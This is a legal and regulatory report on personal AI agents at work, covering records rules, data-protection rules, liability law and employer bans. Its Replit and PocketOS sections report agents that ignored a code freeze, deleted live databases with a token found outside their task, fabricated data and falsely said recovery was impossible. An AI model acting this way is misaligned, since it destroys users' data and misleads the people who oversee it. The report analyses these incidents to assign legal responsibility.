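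In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the derivatives regulator, the CFTC. It admitted that from January 2018 to November 2020 its staff had often discussed securities business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and that it had kept none of these messages. The staff involved included managing directors and other senior supervisors who were supposed to enforce the firm's policies. JPMorgan had also answered SEC subpoenas without searching employees' phones, so investigators in other cases may have missed evidence.

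According to the trade news site Finance Magnates, 16 more firms paid a combined $1.1 billion in 2022, including $125 million each from Barclays, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and UBS. The SEC (2026) counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since its 2022 fiscal year, an average of about $24 million per action. Qatalyst Partners avoided a fine in 2024 by reporting itself, cooperating and fixing the problem.

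### Enforcement since 2025

The last large round came in January 2025, days before the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, stepped down. Twelve firms paid $63.1 million, according to GRIP, a compliance news site. In April 2026, under Gensler's successor, Paul Atkins, the SEC called the cases a "misallocation of Commission resources" that had identified no direct harm to investors. This criticism is only partly convincing, because missing messages also make harm harder to find.

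The SEC refused to give several firms that had already settled the milder terms that others negotiated later, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The rule remained in place, although the SEC planned to propose in October 2026 either clarifying or removing the "business as such" criterion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026).

Brokerage firms also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates them under the SEC's supervision. Global Relay, which sells archiving software, says FINRA has kept imposing considerable fines on firms and individuals for missing records, often in off-channel cases. In *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC's "Back to Basics" Era*, Wingfield (2026) warns brokers not to mistake the SEC's new priorities for a change in what regulators care about. A brokerage firm whose staff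 use personal AI accounts therefore probably faces less risk from the SEC than it would have in 2022, but FINRA could still bring a case.

The SEC has brought cases involving AI, but over different conduct. For example, it charged the founder of a company called Nate with raising more than $42 million through false statements about the company's use of AI.

### Which parts of an agent's work are records

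Neither the SEC nor FINRA has a retention rule specific to AI, according to a panel of lawyers and compliance executives cited in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The panel said existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system does the work.

Suppose a broker connects her personal Claude Pro account to her work mailbox. She asks Claude to find clients with a lot of uninvested cash and email each of them about a bond fund. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid this kind of advice, but the firm's duty to keep records does not depend on those terms. Applying the brokerage rules to each product of Claude's work gives roughly these results:

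| Item | Must the firm keep it? | Does the firm have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Email to a client from the work mailbox | Yes | Yes, if it archives the mailbox |
| Email to a client from a private address | Yes | No |
| Client's order to buy the fund | Yes | Yes, if it went through the firm's systems |
| Draft that the broker emails to her manager for approval | Yes | Yes, if she used work email |
| Draft that nobody sends | Probably not | Only if Claude saved it in the mailbox |
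| The broker's prompts and Claude's answers | Unclear | No |
| Log of what Claude opened and did | No specific rule, but the firm may need it to supervise her | No |

Prompts are the hardest item. SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, asked the SEC to exempt everything that people put into AI tools and everything the tools produce. Its letter, *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), argues that these are not communications between people and requests the exemption "for the avoidance of doubt". The request does not change the law, but it suggests that the current rule is unclear.

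SIFMA's argument works well for a prompt that asks Claude to correct a sentence, which is closer to using a spellchecker than to writing to a colleague. But the broker might also tell Claude that a client is nervous about risk and ask it to make the fund sound safe. If the client later lost money, that prompt could be the best evidence of what went wrong. The rule still depends on whether the prompt is a communication, not on how useful it would be to an investigator. If the broker forwards Claude's answer to a client or colleague, her message is plainly a communication, and the firm must keep it if it concerns the business.

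The firm, rather than the broker or Anthropic, must keep these records. It must store electronic records so that nobody can overwrite or erase them, or so that an audit trail shows every change. A chat in a personal account meets neither standard because the broker can delete it, and Anthropic normally erases deleted chats within 30 days.

An outside company that stores a brokerage firm's records generally has to promise the SEC in writing that it will hand them over on request. SIFMA complains that some cloud companies refuse to make this promise even for the firms that hire them. Anthropic is unlikely to have made one for an employee's personal Pro account.

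### Where the comparison with WhatsApp breaks down

When a JPMorgan trader moved a conversation to WhatsApp, the firm had no record of the conversation. If Claude writes an email from the broker's work mailbox, the firm can archive the email but has no record of how Claude produced it, including which clients Claude considered, what it read about them and whether the broker checked the result. Brokerage firms have never had to record everything a broker thinks before writing to a client, so a regulator would find it harder to build a case on this gap alone.

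The comparison becomes much closer if the agent has its own email address, as OpenAI plans for its dots. If a broker's dot wrote to clients from that address, the whole correspondence would be missing from the firm's records, as it was with WhatsApp.

Personal agents may also be harder to detect. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) advises firms to look for a drop in activity on approved channels, which may mean that staff have moved their conversations elsewhere. An agent that drafts mail in the work mailbox would more likely increase activity there. A prompt also has no human recipient who might keep a copy or report it. A firm would do better to check which outside apps have access to its mailboxes.

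The most important difference between text messages and AI agents is the amount of customer data they expose. A text message usually exposes one conversation, but an agent looking for clients with spare cash may copy details of hundreds of accounts to its provider. Even if the SEC exempted prompts from its record-keeping rules, the firm would still have to protect those details.

### What FINRA and the SEC have said about agents

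FINRA first discussed AI agents in its December 2025 report. It warned that they may act beyond the user's intended authority, disclose sensitive data, and work through so many steps that firms struggle to trace the outcome. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions, restrict what they can do, and decide where a person should step in. For generative AI in general, it suggested storing prompts and outputs and recording which version of a model staff used.

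The next report came out on 7 December 2026. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, a quarter of FINRA's member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA recommends giving agents narrow access, with no access to systems for trading, payments or account changes. It also recommends detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down.

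The SEC has said less about agents specifically. Its fiscal 2026 examination priorities included whether firms adequately supervise their use of AI. Its fiscal 2027 priorities include defences against AI-powered cyberattacks, according to *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026).

FINRA's suggestions are not binding, but its existing supervision rule requires firms to have a system reasonably designed to make staff comply with securities law. A firm would have trouble defending its system if brokers could let personal agents write to clients without anyone noticing. *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, recommends training and approved business tools to reduce "off-channel GenAI usage", borrowing the term "off-channel" from the WhatsApp cases.

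### Customer data under the Safeguards Rule

Two US rules are called the Safeguards Rule. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces one against financial businesses that banking and securities regulators do not oversee, such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. The other is part of the SEC's Regulation S-P and covers brokerage firms, investment companies and registered investment advisers. Banks follow similar standards from their own regulators.

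The FTC's rule requires a written security programme. Among other things, a business must control who can see customer information, log what authorised users do with it, and choose service providers that can protect it. It must also bind them by contract and reassess them periodically. A tax preparer who connects her personal ChatGPT account to a folder of clients' returns bypasses most of these requirements.

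She may also trigger a report to the FTC. The business must notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone acquired unencrypted information about at least 500 consumers without those consumers' authorisation. Her own permission to open the folder does not settle the matter, because the authorisation must come from the consumers. If the agent copied 600 clients' returns to OpenAI, the business would have to explain why this was not an unauthorised acquisition.

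### Regulation S-P and its deadlines

The SEC amended Regulation S-P in 2024 and set compliance dates of 3 December 2025 for larger firms and 3 June 2026 for smaller ones. Firms now need a written plan for responding to unauthorised access to customer information, and SEC examiners planned to check it, according to Orrick's *SEC announces examination priorities for fiscal year 2026* (2025).

If someone has probably accessed or used sensitive customer information without authorisation, the firm must notify the affected customers as soon as practicable and within 30 days of becoming aware of the incident. It need not notify them if a reasonable investigation shows that the information is unlikely to be used in a way that causes substantial harm or inconvenience.

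Suppose the broker's agent sends a file with 800 clients' Social Security numbers to the wrong person. If the firm learns of this on 4 December 2026, it would have to notify the clients by 3 January 2027. It should also investigate the copy that Anthropic received. The broker was allowed to see the numbers but not to pass them on, so the firm would struggle to treat Anthropic's access as authorised. It might still conclude that the copy poses little risk of harm if the broker cooperates and lets the firm see what is in her account.

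Regulation S-P also requires firms to oversee their service providers through due diligence and monitoring. Firms must ensure that a service provider reports a breach of its systems to them within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Unlike the FTC, the SEC does not require a written contract, though a firm would probably struggle to secure such a report without one.

### Is a company the firm never hired a service provider?

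Both American rules define a service provider as someone who gets access to customer information by providing services "directly to" the financial firm. Anthropic provides Claude Pro to the broker, so on the most natural reading Anthropic is not her firm's service provider. One could argue that it is, because she used Claude to do the firm's work. This argument is more plausible if the firm told her to subscribe and paid for the subscription.

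The firm gains little whether or not Anthropic counts as its service provider. If it does, the firm has failed to vet or monitor it. If it doesn't, the firm has let an outsider obtain customer information without any of the controls that apply to service providers. The main practical consequence is that the firm has no assurance of hearing within 72 hours if hackers break into Anthropic's systems.

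### DORA's register and contract terms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, regulates technology suppliers in more detail. It covers most financial firms, including banks, insurers, investment firms and payment companies. Each must keep a register of all its contracts for digital services and make that register available to its supervisor.

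DORA also requires those contracts to state where the supplier processes data, how the firm gets its data back when the contract ends, and how the supplier will help after an incident. Contracts that support critical or important functions must also include audit rights and an exit plan. Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer terms were not written to give an employer any of these rights.

| | FTC Safeguards Rule | Regulation S-P | DORA |
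|---|---|---|---|
| Main notice after an incident | To the FTC within 30 days, if at least 500 consumers are affected | To customers within 30 days | To the supervisor within 24 hours, if the incident is major |
| Contract with technology suppliers | Required | Oversight required, but no written contract | Required, with set terms |
| Register of supplier contracts | No | No | Yes |

Whether a personal subscription belongs in the register is debatable. DORA's definition of a digital service includes services to a firm's "internal" users, which could describe a bank employee who uses Claude Pro at work. But the register lists contracts, and the bank has none with Anthropic. The bank may therefore be right to leave the subscription out, but the employee's use of it still breaches the bank's duties to identify which of its processes depend on outside suppliers and to manage the risk.

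The gap also affects supervisors, who use the registers to find suppliers on which too many financial firms depend. If thousands of bank employees relied on personal Claude accounts, supervisors would not see this in the registers. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisory authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

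A bank would have to end the employee's access or move her to a business account and check that the new contract contains the clauses DORA requires. Adding the consumer subscription to its register would not solve the problem. If the bank authorised the employee to accept the consumer terms on its behalf, it would have a contract to register, but that contract would lack the required clauses. Anthropic's consumer terms for the European Economic Area also forbid business use.

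## When an agent deletes a company's database: Replit, PocketOS and who pays

A company that loses its database to an AI agent will usually bear most of the cost itself. The providers' contracts put the risk on the customer, negligence law seldom compensates purely financial losses, and the EU's new product liability rules exclude data used for work. Two deletions, one on the software platform Replit in July 2025 and one at the software company PocketOS in April 2026, are documented well enough to test each of these routes to compensation. In both cases a founder had chosen the agent and had his own contract with its maker. An employer whose employee brings a personal agent to work is in a weaker position to recover its losses.

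### Lemkin and the Replit agent

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. According to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he used Replit for the app, the database and the agent. The agent could therefore change the live data as well as the code.

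Lemkin paid for Replit's Core plan, then $25 a month, and ran up more than $600 in usage charges within days. It is unclear which contract covered him. Replit has separate terms for consumers and businesses, and the consumer terms do not allow commercial use unless Replit specifies otherwise, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), a page from a service that monitors online terms.

Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission and had put the project under a "code and action freeze", according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). The freeze was an instruction in a chat rather than a technical lock. On the ninth day he found the database empty. When he asked the agent, its answer confirmed that it had deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's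 *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company*.

The agent had also fabricated reports and user data, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). It wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025) pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Vanlightly, a software engineer, writes that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, but Fast Company credits Replit with the recovery.

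Lemkin blamed Replit and asked on X how anyone could use it for a live product. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, promised Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones. Neither man appears to have published the amount of the refund. Lemkin kept using Replit, and his company, SaaStr, credited Replit in *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* with fixing many of the problems within days, though it still doubted that people without a developer should build commercial apps this way.

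### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, Anysphere's programming agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Another company, Railway, hosted the database. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes these steps:

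1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential.
2. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which is a unit of storage.
3. It needed a token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes.
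4. It sent Railway a single delete command. Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the live database.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a written confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the mistake, because language models compose such explanations after the event. The command and the token's permissions are better evidence, and Railway confirms both.

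Railway kept PocketOS's ordinary backups in the same volume, so they appeared to be gone too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but his customers, the rental businesses, had no record of the bookings. He spent the day helping to reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

The data came back on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), says the delete command had only made the backups look unavailable. The deletion took nine seconds, but much of the harm came from the two days before anyone restored a copy that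 Railway still had.

### Who blamed whom

Crane blamed Cursor because it advertised safeguards against destructive commands, and because the agent had broken explicit rules in his project. He considered Railway's failures arguably worse because it asked for no confirmation, stored backups with the original data and issued tokens with unlimited permissions.

Cooper attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. He also acknowledged that the agent had used an old route into Railway's systems that lacked the usual delay, which gave customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website 48 hours to change their mind. Railway has since extended the delay to deletions made by programs.

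Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, limited to a workspace, a project or an environment such as staging, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Even a narrower token might not have helped. If Crane needed it to manage his live service's domains, it would have had to work in the live environment, and Abdelwahab does not describe a token limited to domains.

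The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to the live system. According to Crane, nobody made that decision. He left a powerful token where the agent could read it. That mistake is easier to make, and more likely in a company where staff run agents on their own laptops.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Anthropic or Cursor, though either may have commented later. Before the data was recovered, Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers, but no lawsuit or payment appears to have become public. He told ABC News that he remained "extremely bullish on AI".

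### What the contracts leave to claim

PocketOS had contracts with Cursor and Railway. It probably had none with Anthropic for this work, because Cursor supplied the model.

Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, a user who lets Cursor run code automatically, without reviewing it, assumes all the risks, including "system outages, software defects, data loss, and security vulnerabilities". This clause was already in the version that took effect on 13 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). Crane does not mention whether he had turned on automatic execution. If he had, the clause is a serious obstacle to a claim against Cursor. If he hadn't, and Cursor ran the command anyway, he could argue that he never accepted this risk. He would still face Cursor's "as is" clause, its exclusion of indirect losses and a cap much like Anthropic's.

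Crane might also argue that Cursor misled him. He quotes its documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that would destroy a live system. Cursor would reply that a feature that can stop such commands will not necessarily stop all of them. A fraud claim could get around the cap in California, but Crane would need evidence that Cursor knew its description was false or made it recklessly.

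Railway's terms depend on the plan, and it is unclear which one PocketOS had. Under Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), the customer must make its own backups and is responsible for all uses of the service through its access. Railway promises commercially reasonable safeguards against accidental or unauthorised changes to data. If it breaks this promise, the customer's only remedy is to complain in writing, wait 30 days for a correction or a plan to make one, and then end the contract. For smaller plans, Railway's summary of its *Terms of Service* also mentions the customer's responsibility for credentials and a cap on damages.

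Other hosting companies divide responsibility similarly. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their account, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS's own breach caused the problem. Vercel's *Updates to legal terms* announced new wording for actions that AI takes on a customer's account, including AI from another company that the customer has connected.

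Lemkin would have had a somewhat better argument if Replit's current business terms had applied. In its Commercial Agreement, Replit (2026) warrants that the platform will perform materially as its documentation describes. If the documentation had promised that the agent would respect a freeze, he could have claimed for a breach. But he would have recovered at most what he had paid over the previous year, and nothing for lost profits or interrupted business. He would also have had to defend Replit if a third party, such as one of the executives in the database, claimed to have been harmed by his use of the platform.

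Once the data are restored, the remaining loss is mostly staff time, disruption and annoyed customers. Cursor excludes lost profits and goodwill, and Replit excludes business interruption. The contracts therefore matter even less at this stage, because most of the remaining loss falls into categories they do not cover.

For Claude and ChatGPT, the applicable terms depend on the user's plan. Under Cursor's terms, if a user is working for a company that has a master agreement with Anysphere, that agreement governs her use. An employer with such an agreement could therefore argue that it covers an engineer who used her personal Cursor subscription. An employer without one would have suffered the loss without having a contract.

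### Negligence and purely economic loss

An employer that has no contract with the provider could sue it for negligence. The employer would have to prove that the provider owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. But a liability cap that the employer never accepted may not bind it.

The main obstacle is the rule against recovering purely economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses sued a gas company because they lost customers when a leak drove thousands of residents out of the area. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. The court was concerned that liability would otherwise have no clear limit, since one accident can cost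 many people money.

Suppose an engineer's personal agent deletes her employer's customer database. The firm spends $10,000 restoring it and loses $40,000 in subscriptions. If the deletion counts as damage to property, the firm might recover both amounts. If not, all $50,000 is pure economic loss.

Courts have not settled whether deleted data count as property for this purpose. A firm can more easily argue that they do if the files were on its own computer, because the agent changed the contents of a disk that the firm owns. An appeals court in Karlsruhe decided in 1995 that deleting data from someone's disk could be damage to property under German law. PocketOS's data, however, were on storage provided by Railway, on a disk that still worked and that PocketOS did not own.

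California makes an exception to the rule where the parties have a special relationship, for example where the defendant's work was specifically intended to benefit the claimant. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a builder whose delays had cost it business, although the builder's contract was with the landlord. An employer could compare itself to the restaurant, with its employee in the landlord's place. But the builder knew which restaurant he was renovating, while Anthropic sells Claude Pro to millions of people and usually has no idea who employs them.

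In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the same court held that a claimant generally cannot sue in negligence for economic losses that arise from a contract between the parties. This rule would be an obstacle if PocketOS sued Cursor or Railway for negligence. If it sued Anthropic, the obstacle would be the lack of a special relationship. PocketOS's rental customers would face that second obstacle against all three companies.

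The employer's prospects are better in some European countries. French and Dutch law have no general rule against compensating purely economic loss. A Dutch court would consider whether the provider acted unlawfully, whether the rule it broke was meant to protect the employer and whether the breach caused the loss. The employer would still need to identify something the provider should have done differently.

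### The user's share of the fault

Even a successful negligence claim would yield less if the user was also careless. California reduces damages by the claimant's share of the fault. If a court found the firm half responsible for its $50,000 loss, the firm could recover $25,000.

The employee's carelessness would normally count against her employer, because she was doing its work. The provider could point out that she let the agent run commands unchecked, that she kept a powerful token in an ordinary file, and that the firm had no separate backup. It could also ask why the firm let her install the agent.

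PocketOS would face most of these arguments, but it has good answers to some of them. Crane thought he had backups, and Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more power than the task required. Railway's website delays deletions by 48 hours, which suggests that Railway knew how to prevent accidental deletions and had not done so everywhere.

In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the delete command was immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours applied only to deletions through the website. PocketOS could use this reply as evidence that Railway knew about the gap. The employee also said that Railway's documentation warned of permanent deletion, which Railway could cite in its defence.

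Railway's later repair would be of limited use to PocketOS, because American courts generally do not let a claimant use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove earlier negligence. Companies might otherwise hesitate to make such improvements. The rule does not cover the delay on the website, since Railway had built it before the accident.

Lemkin's own fault is harder to assess. He gave a clear order, which the agent ignored. A developer would probably not have relied on a chat instruction to protect a live database, but Replit also sells its product to non-developers. Lemkin found the rollback despite the agent's false answer. Someone who believed that answer and rebuilt the database by hand would have a good argument that Replit should pay for the wasted work, at least up to the cap.

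### Claims against the employee

Lemkin and Crane ran their own companies, so there was no careless employee to pursue. An employer whose employee let an agent delete a database might well consider seeking compensation from that employee, especially if the agent was forbidden, but employment law usually allows employers to recover little.

Suppose the engineer earns €4,000 a month and the deletion costs her employer €50,000. In the Netherlands she, like the sales assistant at the garden supplies firm, would owe nothing unless she caused the loss intentionally or through deliberate recklessness. In Germany she would owe nothing for slight negligence, and even for gross negligence courts often reduce an employee's share if the loss is far out of proportion to their salary. If a court limited her liability to three months' pay, her employer would recover €12,000.

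Breaking a ban on personal agents does not by itself make the damage intentional. German labour courts distinguish between deliberately breaking an instruction and intending the harm that follows. The engineer may have known that Cursor was forbidden and still expected it to leave the database intact. The ban would matter more in deciding whether she was grossly negligent.

English law is harsher in theory. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver had negligently run over his father, who worked for the same company. The House of Lords held that the driver had to reimburse his employer for the father's compensation. The decision was so unpopular that insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. Employers can still rely on the decision, but few employees could pay for a lost database.

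California's labour code makes an employee liable for a "culpable degree of negligence", but it also requires employers to reimburse employees for necessary losses they incur as a direct consequence of their duties. State rules prevent employers from deducting the cost of an ordinary mistake from wages.

The duty to reimburse could even give the employee a claim against her employer. If Anthropic enforced the indemnity in its general consumer terms against an account manager in California, she could ask her employer to reimburse her because she had used Claude for her work. The employer would find this hard to refuse if it had told her to use her own subscription, but if it had clearly forbidden that, it could answer that the loss was not a necessary part of her job.

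### California's AB 316

A Californian law, AB 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from defending themselves by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

In a Californian lawsuit over PocketOS's data, the law would cover Anthropic as the developer of Claude, and Cursor because it built an agent around the model. Neither could rely on Crane's statement that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative". The law applies equally to users. If a rental company sued PocketOS over its missing bookings, PocketOS could not excuse itself by blaming the agent's independence, and neither could an employer whose account manager had let Claude email the wrong client.

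Railway can probably still use the argument in Cooper's remark about a rogue customer AI. Railway did not develop or use the agent that sent the command, and it was arguing that someone else had caused the damage. AB 316 expressly preserves arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

AB 316 therefore removes one defence, but a claimant must still prove a duty, a breach and damage that the law compensates. The statute does not make developers liable without fault, override a liability cap or create an exception to the rule on purely economic loss. That defence was never very strong, since courts do not normally let people escape responsibility for a tool by pointing out that it malfunctioned.

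### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU law makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products even if nobody was negligent. The previous directive, from 1985, does not mention software. Directive 2024/2853 replaces it for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including software used over the internet, so an AI agent can be a defective product.

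The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive also treats lost data as a form of damage for the first time, but it compensates only for the "destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes". Only individuals can claim, so a company could not use it anyway.

Suppose a self-employed kitchen fitter in Lyon keeps his family's photographs and his firm's customer list on one laptop. He asks an agent to remove duplicate files, and a defect causes it to delete everything. A data recovery company charges him €900 to recover the photographs. He loses €6,000 worth of working time rebuilding the customer list.

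| What the agent damaged | Can he claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Family photographs | Yes, for the €900 |
| Customer list | No |
| Photographs of his own kitchen that he also uses on the firm's website | No |
| The laptop itself, if the agent had made it unusable | Yes, because he also uses it privately |

The last two rows differ because the directive excludes data more readily than other property. It excludes physical property only if the owner uses it *exclusively* for professional purposes. According to the recitals (the explanations at the start of the directive), any professional use is enough to exclude data, because the legislators feared too many lawsuits. The account manager's client files would therefore fall outside the directive even if she kept them in a folder with her holiday plans.

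The kitchen fitter's claim for his photographs would be stronger than any claim under his contract. The provider cannot limit this liability in its terms, so a €100 cap would not apply. The directive also dropped the old one's €500 threshold for property damage. If the photographs have only sentimental value and nobody can recover them, the result depends on whether French law compensates that kind of loss. If he can restore them from a free backup, he may have no loss to claim.

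He would still have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. An agent that deletes originals when asked to remove duplicates seems a good candidate, unlike one that deletes the folder he mistakenly told it to delete. If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or its causal link to the damage, provided he shows it is likely. The court can also order the provider to disclose evidence. His own carelessness may reduce the compensation.

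Vanlightly describes an incident closer to the cases for which the legislators wrote this rule. A few days after Lemkin lost his database, Google's programming agent Gemini CLI deleted the files of a user, Anurag Gupta, who was only trying it out. If the same thing happened to private files in the EU with a product released after the deadline, the user could claim the cost of recovering them. Gupta's case isn't covered because it happened before the deadline.

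The starting date will cause disputes for some time, because providers change their agents constantly. The old rules still cover versions on the market before that date, but an update that substantially modifies the product can count as a new product. Replacing the underlying model might qualify, though correcting a typo in a menu would not.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. At the end of 2025 most were still preparing their laws. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 that would replace the country's Product Liability Act from the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, the kitchen fitter cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not be enough if an old statute covers only physical objects.

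### The AI Liability Directive that never came

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, might have done more for companies. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault, which businesses as well as individuals could have brought. If a claimant had shown that a provider or user had broken a relevant duty, a court could under certain conditions have presumed that this breach caused the AI's harmful output or its failure to produce an output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems.

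The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. Employers must therefore rely on each country's ordinary rules on fault and causation.

The proposal would have helped an employer most in establishing why an agent deleted a database. It left national law to decide whether lost data or lost income should be compensated, so a German firm with its data in the cloud would have faced much the same argument about property as it does now.

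### Who can prevent or insure the loss more cheaply

The main argument for leaving these losses with business users is that they can deal with them at lower cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the law should often place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. A firm knows what its data are worth, while the provider doesn't know whether a $20 subscriber is organising recipes or running a car rental chain's booking system. The firm can also keep a second copy of its data elsewhere, which protects it against fires, ransomware and careless staff as well.

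Insurance is another reason for the firm, rather than the provider, to bear the loss. A firm can buy cover that reflects its turnover and data, provided that the policy does not exclude AI. If the provider had to pay, it would add the expected cost to everyone's subscription. For example, if each year one subscriber in 10,000 lost $50,000, covering the losses would add $5 a year to each subscription. Private users would pay this small amount too, even though nearly all the large losses would occur at businesses. Firms might also take less care with their backups if they knew the provider would pay.

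But the user is not always the one who can most easily prevent the accident. Railway closed the gap in its delete command for all its customers within days. Otherwise, each customer would have had to discover that the website and the programming interface treated the same deletion differently. Likewise, only Replit could separate test databases from live ones on its platform. Crane had followed much of the usual advice, with written safety rules, one of the best available models and what he believed were backups.

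Users also find it difficult to judge the risk they are supposed to insure, because they do not know how often an agent ignores an instruction. The provider can test this and sees many more accidents than any one customer. Making the provider pay for some of these accidents would give it a stronger reason to improve the agent. The cost per subscriber in the example is low enough that providers could probably cover it, at least up to a moderate limit.

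Both sides have a point, because who should pay depends on the type of loss. A firm should normally be able to restore its own data, so there is a good case for making it bear the loss if it has no backup. That case is much weaker when a provider's advertised safeguard fails or its agent gives false advice about recovery. Replit now accepts part of the responsibility by backing up the databases it manages, while the customer reviews the code and approves sensitive actions. Customers on its Core plan can restore a database from the past seven days, and those on the Pro plan, which costs $100 a month, from the past 28.

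Shadow AI weakens the argument about insurance more than the argument about backups. An employer that doesn't know about an agent cannot tell its insurer about it or choose a plan with a longer restore period. But it can still keep a copy of its database that no employee's login or token can delete, and that copy survives no matter whose agent sent the delete command.

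## Attempts to close the gap: bans, account controls, contracts and insurance

Employers can ban personal AI agents, restrict which accounts staff use, buy business accounts or insure against losses. Bans and account controls work mainly on the employer's own devices, networks and email addresses. A business account gives the employer a contract with the AI provider, which is missing when staff use personal accounts, but leaves most of the financial risk with the employer. Insurance may cover some of that risk, but since January 2026 US insurers have had standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

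### The OpenClaw bans

In February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned about OpenClaw, an open-source agent. People install it themselves, connect it to a model such as Claude and can let it control the mouse and keyboard. Employers can't easily control it by contract because no supplier of the agent offers them a data processing agreement, although the company that runs the model still receives data.

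In the same month, the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun told staff, including developers, that they were restricting OpenClaw, according to Financial News' *AI Freely Controls Computers* (2026). Kakao's notice, quoted in Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks*, restricted its use on "the corporate network and on work devices". An employee who runs OpenClaw on her own laptop at home and connects it to her work mailbox is using neither the corporate network nor a work device.

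China's industry ministry at first warned about insecure installations of OpenClaw without banning it. In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices against installing it on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported that some of them had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it. Some bans also covered personal phones that used the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

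Data protection authorities mostly gave advice. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, like the Dutch authority, published a statement on the risks of agents that request extensive permissions, according to CUHK's *Beware of agentic AI security risks*.

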